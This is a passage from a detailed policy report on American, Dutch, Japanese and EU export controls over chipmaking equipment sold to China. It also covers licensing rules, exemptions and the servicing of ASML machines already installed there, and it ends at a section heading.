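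Suppliers also need a licence to send Chinese toolmakers any item on the control list for use in building chipmaking machines, even if another company first builds the item into a foreign-made component. American and allied companies that have less sensitive parts made in China may continue to do so under a temporary licence, which the December 2024 rule set to expire at the end of 2026.

"Knowing" includes having reason to know, and BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make a seller suspicious. It added eight in December 2024. One is an order for advanced equipment from a fab that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is an order from a distributor with no factory for a machine that the maker would normally install. A seller should also hesitate if a new customer shares senior engineers with a company on the Entity List, or asks for repairs to a machine that has been altered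 for more advanced work. The seller has to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations it names. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), reports 140 additions to the list in December 2024. BIS attached a new label, Footnote 5, to nine of these and to seven existing entries. The label marks organisations that BIS connects with advanced chip production, and it extends American law to much of the foreign-made equipment they buy.

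BIS can let suppliers sell ordinary equipment without a licence to listed fabs that make only older chips. The suppliers must give 45 days' notice, report the installation and confirm each year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Only one company qualified at the start, though BIS expected 306 advance notices a year.

### What Americans may do

American rules also restrict what American citizens and companies can do with foreign machines. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that BIS had long required them to obtain a licence before supporting work on weapons of mass destruction, even if they supplied no American goods. In October 2022 BIS decided that helping an advanced Chinese fab could amount to such support. An American company therefore needs a licence to repair a wholly foreign machine in one of these fabs,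 or to ship the most advanced types of foreign machine to anyone in China.

The restriction initially applied to Americans who worked for foreign toolmakers. Since October 2023, BIS has exempted those whose employers are based in certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. A Dutch toolmaker can therefore send an American engineer to a Chinese fab where an American toolmaker could not.

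### Counting American parts

A foreign-made machine falls under American law if controlled American parts account for more than a certain share of its value, the de minimis threshold. For most goods going to China the threshold is 25 per cent. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for China count towards it:

American share = value of controlled American parts ÷ price of the machine × 100

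Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $60 million and contains $9 million worth of such parts. Its American share is 15 per cent, so it falls outside the regulations on this test. If the share were 30 per cent, the maker could bring it below the threshold by switching to non-American suppliers, the reaction CSET warned about.

BIS has removed the threshold for some machines, so any controlled American content is enough to bring them under American rules. In October 2023 it did this for the older immersion machines when they were intended for making advanced logic chips. The zero threshold does not apply if the country from which the machine is first exported has put it on its own control list. Japan had already done so in July 2023, so the real target was Dutch machines. The Netherlands met the same condition when it took over the licensing of these machines in September 2024, and the zero threshold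 stopped applying to them.

### The three packages

In October 2022 BIS created a control-list entry for machines essential to making advanced chips, the end-use rule for advanced fabs and the limits on American support for those fabs. It also issued two new foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. These rules covered AI chips and supercomputers, so foreign chipmaking machines with few American parts remained outside BIS's control.

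The October 2023 package moved the controlled machines into entries 3B001 and 3B002 and added further types. It extended the licence requirement, which already covered China and Macau, to the other countries under American arms embargoes. It also claimed American jurisdiction over older immersion machines.

By December 2024 BIS had concluded that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. The third package brought those machines under American law with two more foreign direct product rules. To restrict multiple patterning, it also added list entries for equipment that deposits the dense carbon masks the method requires, machines that measure overlay to better than half a nanometre, and software that divides a pattern among several reticles. Another new entry covers nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist instead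 of projecting it.

The same package controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory and closed a gap in the definition of advanced DRAM. Under the 2022 definition, memory makers could rearrange or stack the cells to fit more data on a chip without crossing the 18-nanometre threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced that threshold with limits on cell area and density. It amended the December rule six weeks later (BIS, 2025) and, according to Allen and Goldston, changed the definition of an advanced chip again that month.

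BIS also clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or machine, needs the same permission as the product. If BIS lists a customer after the sale, the supplier needs a licence to renew the customer's key.

### One chip is enough

The simplest foreign direct product is something that a foreign company makes directly from American technology or software. BIS can also claim the output of a foreign plant if a major piece of the plant's equipment is itself a product of American technology. This is how it controls AI chips made in Taiwan. The rules of December 2024 went one step further and covered machines that merely contain something from such a plant. The chain can run like this:

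1. An American company develops an etching machine.
2. A fab in Taiwan uses the etcher to make a simple controller chip.
3. A Dutch toolmaker puts the chip on a circuit board inside a lithography machine.
4. A Chinese fab orders the lithography machine.

American law can now apply to a lithography machine even if it contains no American parts. BIS presumes that the law applies to any machine with at least one chip in it, because American equipment, or foreign equipment derived from American technology, is common in the world's fabs. A seller may try to prove otherwise, but it would have to trace every chip in the machine through fabrication, testing and packaging, which all count as production.

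The change reaches foreign-made machines through two provisions. A de minimis clause removes the percentage threshold for machines that contain a chip of American origin. The direct product rules cover machines that contain even one chip, from any country, made with American-derived equipment, and are so broad that the de minimis clause adds little. Allen and Goldston describe the change as treating effectively all chips on earth as American, which is right about its reach but merges the two provisions. The direct product rules also reduce what a foreign toolmaker can gain by avoiding American suppliers. Replacing American parts can bring a machine below a percentage threshold, but the direct product rules still apply unless the new chips come from a production line with no American-derived equipment.

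BIS wrote two versions of the rule. The country-wide version covers the most advanced machines, those that need a licence for all of China, whoever the Chinese buyer is. The Footnote 5 version covers most other listed equipment, including the older immersion machines in 3B993. It applies if an organisation marked with that footnote is a party to the deal, or if the item will go into equipment that such an organisation has ordered.

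### The exempt countries

BIS claimed jurisdiction over these machines but largely exempted its closest partners. Under the country-wide version of the rule, a company in any of 33 named countries can export them without an American licence, unless its parent company is from China or another embargoed country. The list includes the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

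BIS explained that the exempt governments belong to international export control arrangements and have the legal authority to control the important machines themselves. It did not require them to use that authority in any particular way. A country outside the 33 can get the same treatment only if it puts the machines on its own control list and judges applications by the same policy as BIS. The Netherlands and Japan need to do neither, so they can approve a sale that BIS would refuse. The MATCH Act would limit their freedom to do so.

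The Footnote 5 version has a more complicated exemption, which depends on where the machine ships from and where the seller's ultimate parent company is based.

| Machine ships from | Seller's parent is based in | Equipment that needs an American licence for a Footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands, Japan or another of the 33 | Anywhere except China and other embargoed countries | None |
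| The Netherlands, Japan or another of the 33 | China | Machines in 3B993 |
| South Korea | Anywhere except China and other embargoed countries | Machines in 3B993, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan | One of the 33 | Machines in 3B993 |
| Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan | The United States, South Korea or Taiwan | All equipment that the rule covers |

The last row shows that the rule also restricts what American companies can supply from factories abroad. The United States is not among the 33, so an American toolmaker now needs a licence to supply a Footnote 5 fab from a factory in Malaysia, even if the machine contains few American parts. Dutch and Japanese rivals with factories there face fewer restrictions.

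BIS recognised that its controls could shift sales to foreign rivals whose machines are exempt. If a Chinese fab could buy an exempt foreign machine that does the same job, officials judge the licence application case by case rather than refusing it automatically. This does not apply if the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets another policy.

### An immersion machine from the Netherlands

The $60 million machine in the earlier example is an immersion machine with an overlay of 2 nanometres, and controlled American parts make up 15 per cent of its value. A Dutch company ships it from the Netherlands to a Chinese fab that makes 7-nanometre logic chips and has the Footnote 5 label.

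| Layer | How it applies | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | The machine fits 3B993, which matters only if American law applies to it | None on this ground alone |
| Ordinary de minimis threshold | The American share is below 25 per cent | None |
| Zero threshold for older immersion machines | The claim lapses because the Netherlands controls the machine | None |
| Footnote 5 direct product rule | The machine contains chips, so American law applies, but the seller is exempt | None |
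| End-use rule for advanced fabs | BIS leaves Footnote 5 buyers to the Entity List rules | None |
| Limits on US persons | American staff of the Dutch company are exempt | None |
| Dutch export law | The machine is on the Dutch control list | Yes, from the Dutch government |

The end-use rule covers any item under American jurisdiction, which includes this machine because of the direct product rule. It would therefore have undone the exemption if BIS had not excluded Footnote 5 buyers from that part of the rule. If the same fab did not have the Footnote 5 label, the direct product rule would not apply to this older machine, so the end-use rule would not apply either. In both cases, the Dutch government decides whether to allow the export.

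Small changes to the facts would make an American licence necessary. If the American share were 30 per cent, the machine would fall under American law in the ordinary way, and the exemption for direct products would not help. The company would also need a licence if it shipped the machine from a warehouse in Singapore, or if a Chinese-owned dealer exported it from the Netherlands. A licence would be needed, too, if the machine were already in China and the Dutch company's local subsidiary transferred it from another customer to the Footnote 5 fab. Moving it from a warehouse to the fab for which it was always intended does not count as such a transfer.

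A newer immersion machine, with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, falls under 3B001. The country-wide direct product rule then applies instead of the Footnote 5 rule, but it too exempts the Dutch exporter, which again has to apply to its own government for a licence.

### Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

The end-use rule depends on what a building in China produces, whoever owns it, so it also affects the Chinese plants of TSMC and of Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory makers. BIS chose a more lenient policy for such plants from the start and later named them validated end users, which lets suppliers ship them approved goods without applying for a licence each time. Morgan Lewis notes that the December 2024 package removed three other companies from that programme.

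In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke the status of the Korean plants at the end of the year, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status at the same time. BIS then gave all three companies annual licences for 2026. The licences let their fabs keep running and maintaining their lines, but companies that plan equipment purchases several years ahead now depend on permission that Washington reconsiders every year.

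### BIS in 2026 and the affiliates rule

BIS has been far less active on machines since the third package. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after the bill was introduced in April 2026, says that BIS had not substantively updated the controls since December 2024. The agency's large rule of November 2026 concerns computing power, and none of its main changes concerns chipmaking machines. BIS presents the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) include licences for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and tighter checks on chips that foundries make for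 outside designers.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 is also unresolved. The Entity List normally applies only to the organisations on it, so a listed company can buy through a legally separate subsidiary until BIS lists that subsidiary too. The Affiliates Rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations hold 50 per cent or more, directly or through other companies. Stakes would be added together, so a fab would be covered if one listed company owned 30 per cent of it and another owned 25 per cent. Subsidiaries would also inherit the consequences of Footnote 5. The rule would still not cover a company that a listed firm finances or directs without owning half of it.

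The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Beijing extended the suspension of its controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November, and attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks. The matching terms suggest that the two governments are trading one set of restrictions against the other. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect in January 2027.

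## What the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers control

Because BIS exempts exports from 33 countries, Dutch and Japanese law determines most of what ASML, Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers in the two countries may ship to China. Both governments rely on lists of machines. Neither has an equivalent of the American rules on advanced fabs and listed chipmakers, and their controls do not single out China by name.

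### The understanding of January 2023

The United States took a risk when it acted alone in October 2022. BIS restricted 11 types of machine for which China had no foreign substitute at the time. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Chinese companies would probably have needed decades to replace them unaided, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Toolmakers in those countries had seen little profit in challenging American companies in these niches, but a large Chinese market without American competitors might have changed their minds. The industry uses the term "backfilling" for when a supplier in one country takes sales that another country has forbidden its own companies to make.

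The three governments disclosed little about their talks. In December 2022 a Dutch newspaper reported an accord on chip technology. When members of the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked about it, the government referred them to an earlier letter and a confidential briefing. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but published nothing. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. CSIS thought the secrecy was meant to give China less reason to retaliate.

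Japan publicly kept its distance from the United States. In February 2023, a reporter asked Minister Nishimura, the head of Japan's trade ministry, METI, about the agreement and noted that China had accounted for 33 per cent of Japanese toolmakers' sales in fiscal 2021 (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura*, 2023). The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) observed that month that METI had announced no measures. Nishimura announced some on 31 March but denied that Japan had coordinated them with the United States, according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the American ambassador hailed them as "another win for economic security".

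People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that the allies would restrict advanced lithography machines and prevent backfilling. CSIS inferred the rest. It reasoned that the restrictions probably covered immersion machines as well as EUV machines, because the Netherlands was already refusing to license EUV machines for China and an agreement covering only those would have added little. An American commission on AI and national security had also recommended in 2021 that the three countries restrict both types.

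The later rules largely matched this guess, although the Dutch government at first controlled only the newer immersion machines. CSIS also expected the allies to treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs differently, as BIS does, and thought the understanding might cover consulting services. Neither government has published such a rule. Officials could still favour foreign-owned fabs in practice, because they do not have to publish how they judge licence applications.

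### From EUV to older immersion machines

EUV machines are on the European Union's common control list, so ASML needs a licence to ship one outside the EU. No Dutch order bans their sale to China, but the Dutch government stopped granting licences for China in 2019.

The Netherlands needed a new rule to control immersion machines because the EU list did not cover them. The EU list followed that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 countries that agrees by consensus on which goods to control. It covered machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less, but it calculated this resolution using the Rayleigh formula with a k1 of 0.35, which gives about 50 nanometres for an immersion machine. The Dutch government kept the 45-nanometre limit but lowered k1 to 0.25, the value BIS uses, which reduces the result to 36 nanometres.

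Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, announced the plan in a March 2023 letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The government published the resulting order in the official gazette as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) and has since amended it three times.

| In force | What changed |
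|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, three kinds of deposition machine, and EUV pellicles (membranes that keep dust off the reticle) with the equipment to make them |
| 7 September 2024 | Licences for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm |
| 1 April 2025 | Licences for more deposition machines, and for cleaning, inspection and measuring machines, lithography upgrades and mask-correction software |
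| 15 November 2025 | The newer immersion machines and several other items move to the EU's common list |

According to van Gerven's *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, the 2023 Dutch order covers ASML's machines from the NXT:2000i onward. It also affects ASM International, because one of its deposition entries covers atomic layer deposition of the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage. The order also applies to specially designed parts, software and the technical knowledge needed to develop, build or use the machines. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that.

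The 2024 extension added ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, the older machines over which BIS had claimed authority a year earlier. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), which ordered the extension, identifies them only by their overlay. The ministry forecast nine applications at first and five a year after that. These figures are a poor guide to how much trade is at stake because they count applications rather than machines.

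Dutch officials examine the buyer only when the product is on the list. The exporter must then name the recipient and the final user in the licence application. Customs receives the application and may ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it later for reasons of foreign or security policy.

The April 2025 additions resemble parts of the American package of December 2024. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) covers certain systems that measure overlay, and upgrades that raise the output of controlled immersion machines. BIS had controlled similar products six weeks before the Dutch order appeared, so the two governments were probably still comparing control lists. In the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), trade minister Reinette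 Klever attributed the change to growing security risks and said it affected "only a very limited number of technologies and goods".

### The room that EU law leaves

The EU's dual-use regulation governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Every member state must require a licence to export goods on the common list outside the EU, but each government decides on applications from its own exporters.

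The regulation offers two ways to control other goods. Article 4 is a catch-all that covers unlisted goods because of their likely use, such as in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Article 9 lets a member state draw up its own list for reasons of public security or human rights, provided it notifies the European Commission. The Dutch chose Article 9, although CSIS had expected them to rely on Article 4 because Washington kept stressing that China used advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Article 9 suited the broader aims in Schreinemacher's letter, which CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* summarises as preventing undesirable end uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependence and keeping the Dutch lead in technology.

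The EU's single market leaves a gap in national export controls. The Dutch order applies only to exports from the Netherlands out of the EU, so a company can move a listed machine to another member state without a licence. If a dealer there sells it to China, that member state's rules apply. Article 10 allows a member state to require a licence for goods on another member's national list, but does not oblige it to.

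Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025 that the EU could not require its members to control chip technology. The Commission closed this gap for the newer immersion machines that September, when it added a group of chipmaking machines to the common list, effective 15 November. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed these machines from the Dutch list, along with EUV pellicles and the deposition machines of 2023. Older immersion machines and most of the April 2025 additions remain only on the Dutch list.

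Germany is subject to the same regulation and could use Article 9 as the Dutch did. It matters mainly as a supplier of parts, such as the Zeiss optics on which ASML depends. CSIS argued in 2023 that the understanding would last only if Germany and South Korea both joined.

### Japan's 23 types of machine

Japanese export law has three layers, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 gives the government general power to control exports, a cabinet order names the categories of goods, and a ministerial order gives their technical details. METI could add chipmaking machines by changing the ministerial order, without a new law.

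It issued the change on 23 May 2023, and it took effect two months later. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) sorts the 23 new entries by type:

- 11 for deposition
- 4 for lithography
- 3 for etching
- 3 for cleaning
- 1 for heat treatment
- 1 for inspection

Japan's list covers more steps of chipmaking than the first Dutch order, which fits the wider range of machines that Japanese companies build. TechHQ reported that about ten companies would need licences. METI defined some machines by the technology they use and others by their performance, according to the translation in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023) reports that the amendment also covers programs designed for the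 newly listed items.

Japan's licence requirement applies to every destination, but exporters can use a simpler bulk licence for 42 friendly countries and territories. Sales to China need individual approval, so Japan directs most of its scrutiny at China without naming it.

METI has made smaller changes since then. In September 2024 it added to its control list some scanning electron microscopes used to examine chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the successors to FinFETs. A guide by the Japanese company TIMEWELL covers four recent amendments to the export rules and treats the version dated 14 February 2026 as current. Most chipmaking machines remain under Item 7, the electronics section of the list.

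### Where the three systems differ

The Netherlands and Japan have strong powers over listed machines but weak powers otherwise. Allen and Goldston found that EU countries have no general equivalent of the Entity List and must use sanctions to restrict particular companies. Japan keeps a list of foreign buyers, but only for concerns about weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and both countries' catch-all controls have similar limits. Their controls on services apply only to weapons of mass destruction, and neither government shares BIS's view that helping an advanced chip fab can count as support for such weapons.

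The table describes the controls as of early December 2026. The Japanese entries on buyers and servicing are based on Allen and Goldston's March 2025 survey.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Licence for any buyer in China | Licence for all exports outside the EU; refused for China since 2019 | Licence for all destinations, but no Japanese maker |
| Newer immersion machines (overlay up to 1.5 nm) | Licence for any buyer in China | Licence for all exports outside the EU | Licence for all destinations |
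| Older immersion machines (1.5 to 2.4 nm) | Licence for named buyers and advanced fabs | Licence for all exports outside the EU | Licence for all destinations |
| Deposition, etching and cleaning | Most advanced types: any buyer in China; others: named buyers and advanced fabs | Listed types, mainly deposition and cleaning | 17 types added in 2023 |
| Measuring and inspection | Most advanced types: any buyer in China; others: named buyers and advanced fabs | Listed types, mostly since April 2025 | One type added in 2023, some electron microscopes in 2024 |
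| Named chipmakers | Entity List | No list; sanctions only | List limited to weapons-related concerns |
| Unlisted machine for an advanced fab | Licence | No licence unless a weapons or military use is likely | No licence unless a weapons or military use is likely |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Case by case | No presumption of denial, according to 2023 reports |
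| Servicing | Licence for Americans who support advanced fabs, with an exemption for staff of allied companies | No control on the work itself; licence for listed parts, software and knowledge | No control on the work itself; licence for listed programs and technology |

The Dutch and Japanese licence requirement for older immersion machines is wider than the American one because it covers every Chinese buyer. The American rules are stricter on equipment that is on no country's control list. If an advanced SMIC fab wants an unlisted cleaning machine, for example, an American toolmaker needs a licence and will probably not get one, while a Japanese company can ship a comparable machine from Japan without asking METI, unless it has reason to suspect a weapons-related use.

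Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official whom Allen and Goldston quote, had predicted such differences to a Senate committee in February 2023. He said the allies would not restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese fabs or sales to companies on the Entity List, and he expected no special controls on supplies to Chinese toolmakers. The Dutch order covers parts specially designed for a listed machine, but a general-purpose valve or pump that a Chinese company builds into its own etcher can fall outside it.

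Companies can also avoid the controls by moving production abroad, because the allies have no meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Allen and Goldston give the example of a dispute in which Japan began in 2019 to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their Korean subsidiaries. Production of a lithography machine would be harder to relocate, because the machine has thousands of suppliers and the Dutch and Japanese control lists cover some of the knowledge that a new factory would need.

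### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is a small but capable producer of chipmaking machines. Its government can restrict exports to particular users, but it has more experience using its law against leaking industrial technology. According to an industry report cited by Allen and Goldston, Seoul has often used this law to stop companies transferring knowledge to China, even without a direct link to weapons. The main purpose is to protect Korean companies' competitive position.

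Taiwan matters more for its fabs than for the equipment it makes. Its government publicly supported the American rules of October 2022, and separate laws restrict what its citizens and companies may do for China's chip industry. Allen and Goldston found in March 2025 that no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese chip companies. Taiwan did so that June by adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

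### Why the gaps remain

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, answered parliamentary questions in May 2026 in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026). He wrote that the EU's dual-use regulation makes Dutch policy country-neutral and requires officials to judge each application on its merits. He added that an export control is not an export ban, and repeated these points a month later in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026).

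The argument is stronger for some gaps than for others. A Dutch minister cannot simply copy the Entity List, and EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. But the same regulation has not stopped the Netherlands from refusing EUV machines to China year after year. When the first immersion rule appeared, van Gerven wrote that people in the industry expected Chinese customers to be refused immersion machines too. Case-by-case review can therefore be as strict as a presumption of denial. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict it is, because the Dutch government does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other states.

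Japan's laws are even less of an obstacle to export controls, since METI imposed the 2023 controls under a 1949 law. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain why the allies do less than the United States, but they leave open whether poor American diplomacy or weak political will was more to blame.

The Dutch and Japanese governments avoid naming China partly because they fear retaliation. In March 2023 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that the new controls would "not be without consequences". The following month the Dutch government told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), that it was discussing its "country-neutral" measures with other governments, including China's. Nishimura also said that Japan had no particular country in mind. Neutral wording also fits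 the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding document rules out action against any state or group of states. The target is still fairly obvious, but the wording lets both governments present a refused export licence as a judgement about one machine and one buyer.

The American and Dutch governments also have different aims. Washington wants as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, so it has reason to deny an advanced Chinese fab every machine, spare part and engineer. Sjoerdsma describes the Dutch approach as "surgical" and aimed at weapons proliferation and undesirable end uses. In 2023 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it wanted to avoid needless disruption to the supply of mature technology, but would consider further controls if exports of more common machines threatened security. It extended the rules to older immersion machines in 2024, so Dutch policy can move closer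 to American policy when ministers accept the security case.

The allies tend to act later than the United States. The Netherlands and Japan announced their first controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the interval to stock up. A *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite found that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

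## Servicing, spare parts and components

The machines Chinese fabs have already bought need engineers, software and a steady supply of parts, and the companies that built them still provide much of this support. American toolmakers stopped supporting China's advanced fabs in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers did not. Even people who favour strict export controls disagree about whether the Dutch and Japanese companies should stop too.

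### What keeps a machine running

ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff inside fabs, according to ChinaTalk. These engineers carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and swap parts. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* also lists software updates, repairs and the replacement of consumables. Fabs want help nearby because idle time is expensive. If an immersion machine handles 6,000 wafers a day and each wafer of 7-nanometre chips needs 34 lithography steps, the fab loses about 176 finished wafers for every day the machine is idle.

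Software affects a lithography machine's accuracy as well as whether it works at all. An anonymous engineer with decades in the industry, writing as Lithos Graphien, explained in *Lithography* (2024) that many improvements in overlay came from better correction programs or extra measurements. ASML could therefore send out an update that made a banned machine less accurate, which might bring it back within the rules and let ASML keep supporting it. One reader doubted this would last, because Chinese programmers could undo the change.

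Some parts wear out in normal use, such as the excimer laser, a gas laser that produces the ultraviolet light in a DUV machine. An ASML engineer replaces the laser, but it usually comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A routine repair in Shanghai can therefore depend on the export rules of two countries.

Servicing is also a large business. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading machines worldwide in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*). ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied toolmaker's income. That figure can hardly apply to ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its total sales in 2026, including new machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

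### Who does the work

Most of the engineers who service foreign machines in China are Chinese. ChinaTalk found that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors too. Specialists travel from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some jobs. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing.

According to McGuire, the American limits on support for advanced Chinese fabs led American companies to end on-site and remote maintenance there. The restrictions can be extended to more fabs. In April 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described Commerce Department letters that restricted American toolmakers' supplies to plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Hua Hong was not under trade sanctions, but Reuters had reported the month before that it could make 7-nanometre chips.

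Dutch and Japanese engineers may still work in such fabs, although their employers need licences for listed parts, software and technical knowledge. By March 2024, Washington was asking its allies to end some of this servicing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US urges allies to ban companies from servicing key chip-making tools*. *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (Van Gerven, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report from that August that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best immersion machines in China expire at the end of 2024.

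McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs. The Dutch government was still allowing servicing in April 2026, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). Either the government renewed the licences after all or the restrictions were narrower than Bloomberg's sources expected.

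American law still limits which parts ASML can use. The company has said it can service restricted Chinese fabs, but only without American content, and that a wider ban would affect only a few fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee on the CCP saw.

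### How many ASML machines China has

Published figures for ASML machines in China range from 350 to 1,400, mainly because they count different things. The higher figure comes from an interview with Shen Bo, ASML's China president, in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). That figure includes measuring machines and the simpler dry lithography machines as well as immersion machines.

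A third figure, 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, is a mistake. Shen also said that ASML wanted to be able to build 500 to 600 DUV machines a year by about the end of 2025. That target was for worldwide production, according to a correction to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*.

The figure of about 350 covers only immersion machines. *Lithography War* (2026), which the same engineer wrote under the slightly different pen name @lithos_graphein, gives it as an estimate and values the machines at over $25 billion, or about $71 million each.

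Shen's total is now out of date. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and the Select Committee calculates that 59 per cent of them, nearly 250, went to China. China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. Many of the machines in dispute are therefore probably only a few years old.

### Would the fabs stop within a year?

According to ChinaTalk, some experts expect all the allied machines in China's advanced fabs to stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron no longer service them. McGuire gives no date but thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's best machines might be inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and spare parts. Allied servicing continued, so nobody could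 test this forecast.

The prediction of failure within a year rests on three doubtful assumptions: that parts stop arriving when the engineers leave, that the fabs have few in stock, and that nobody else can do the repairs. Lithos Graphien, an engineer, wrote in 2024 that immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and much longer without spare parts. Graphien expected each machine to end up as an "idle boat anchor" if it received no parts at all, but thought Chinese companies might stockpile key parts first.

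ChinaTalk doubts that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese engineers would leave, since they live in China and the fabs could hire them directly at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, but Beijing RSLaser might supply lasers, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies made from leaked designs. The MATCH Act's servicing clause also does not make clear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers after ASML withdrew.

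There is some evidence that Chinese fabs can find parts for themselves. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, SMIC and other chipmakers are upgrading installed immersion machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market components. A reader of Lithos Graphien's article pointed to a Dutch news report that Russia was still getting spare parts for its older ASML machines, apparently mostly through China. The engineer noted that most spare parts fit both banned and permitted ASML machines. A fab could therefore order a part for a permitted machine and install it in a banned one.

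But a machine kept running with such parts may not stay accurate enough for advanced chips. TrendForce expects outside repair companies to struggle with precision components, proprietary software and the settings for each process. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may work more slowly and China could not build enough of them immediately. China has no such substitute in lithography, and if its ASML machines failed, advanced chipmaking there might stop for some years.

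A servicing ban would therefore do most damage if it cut off lithography parts, and much less if it only sent the engineers home.

### What happened after the Americans left

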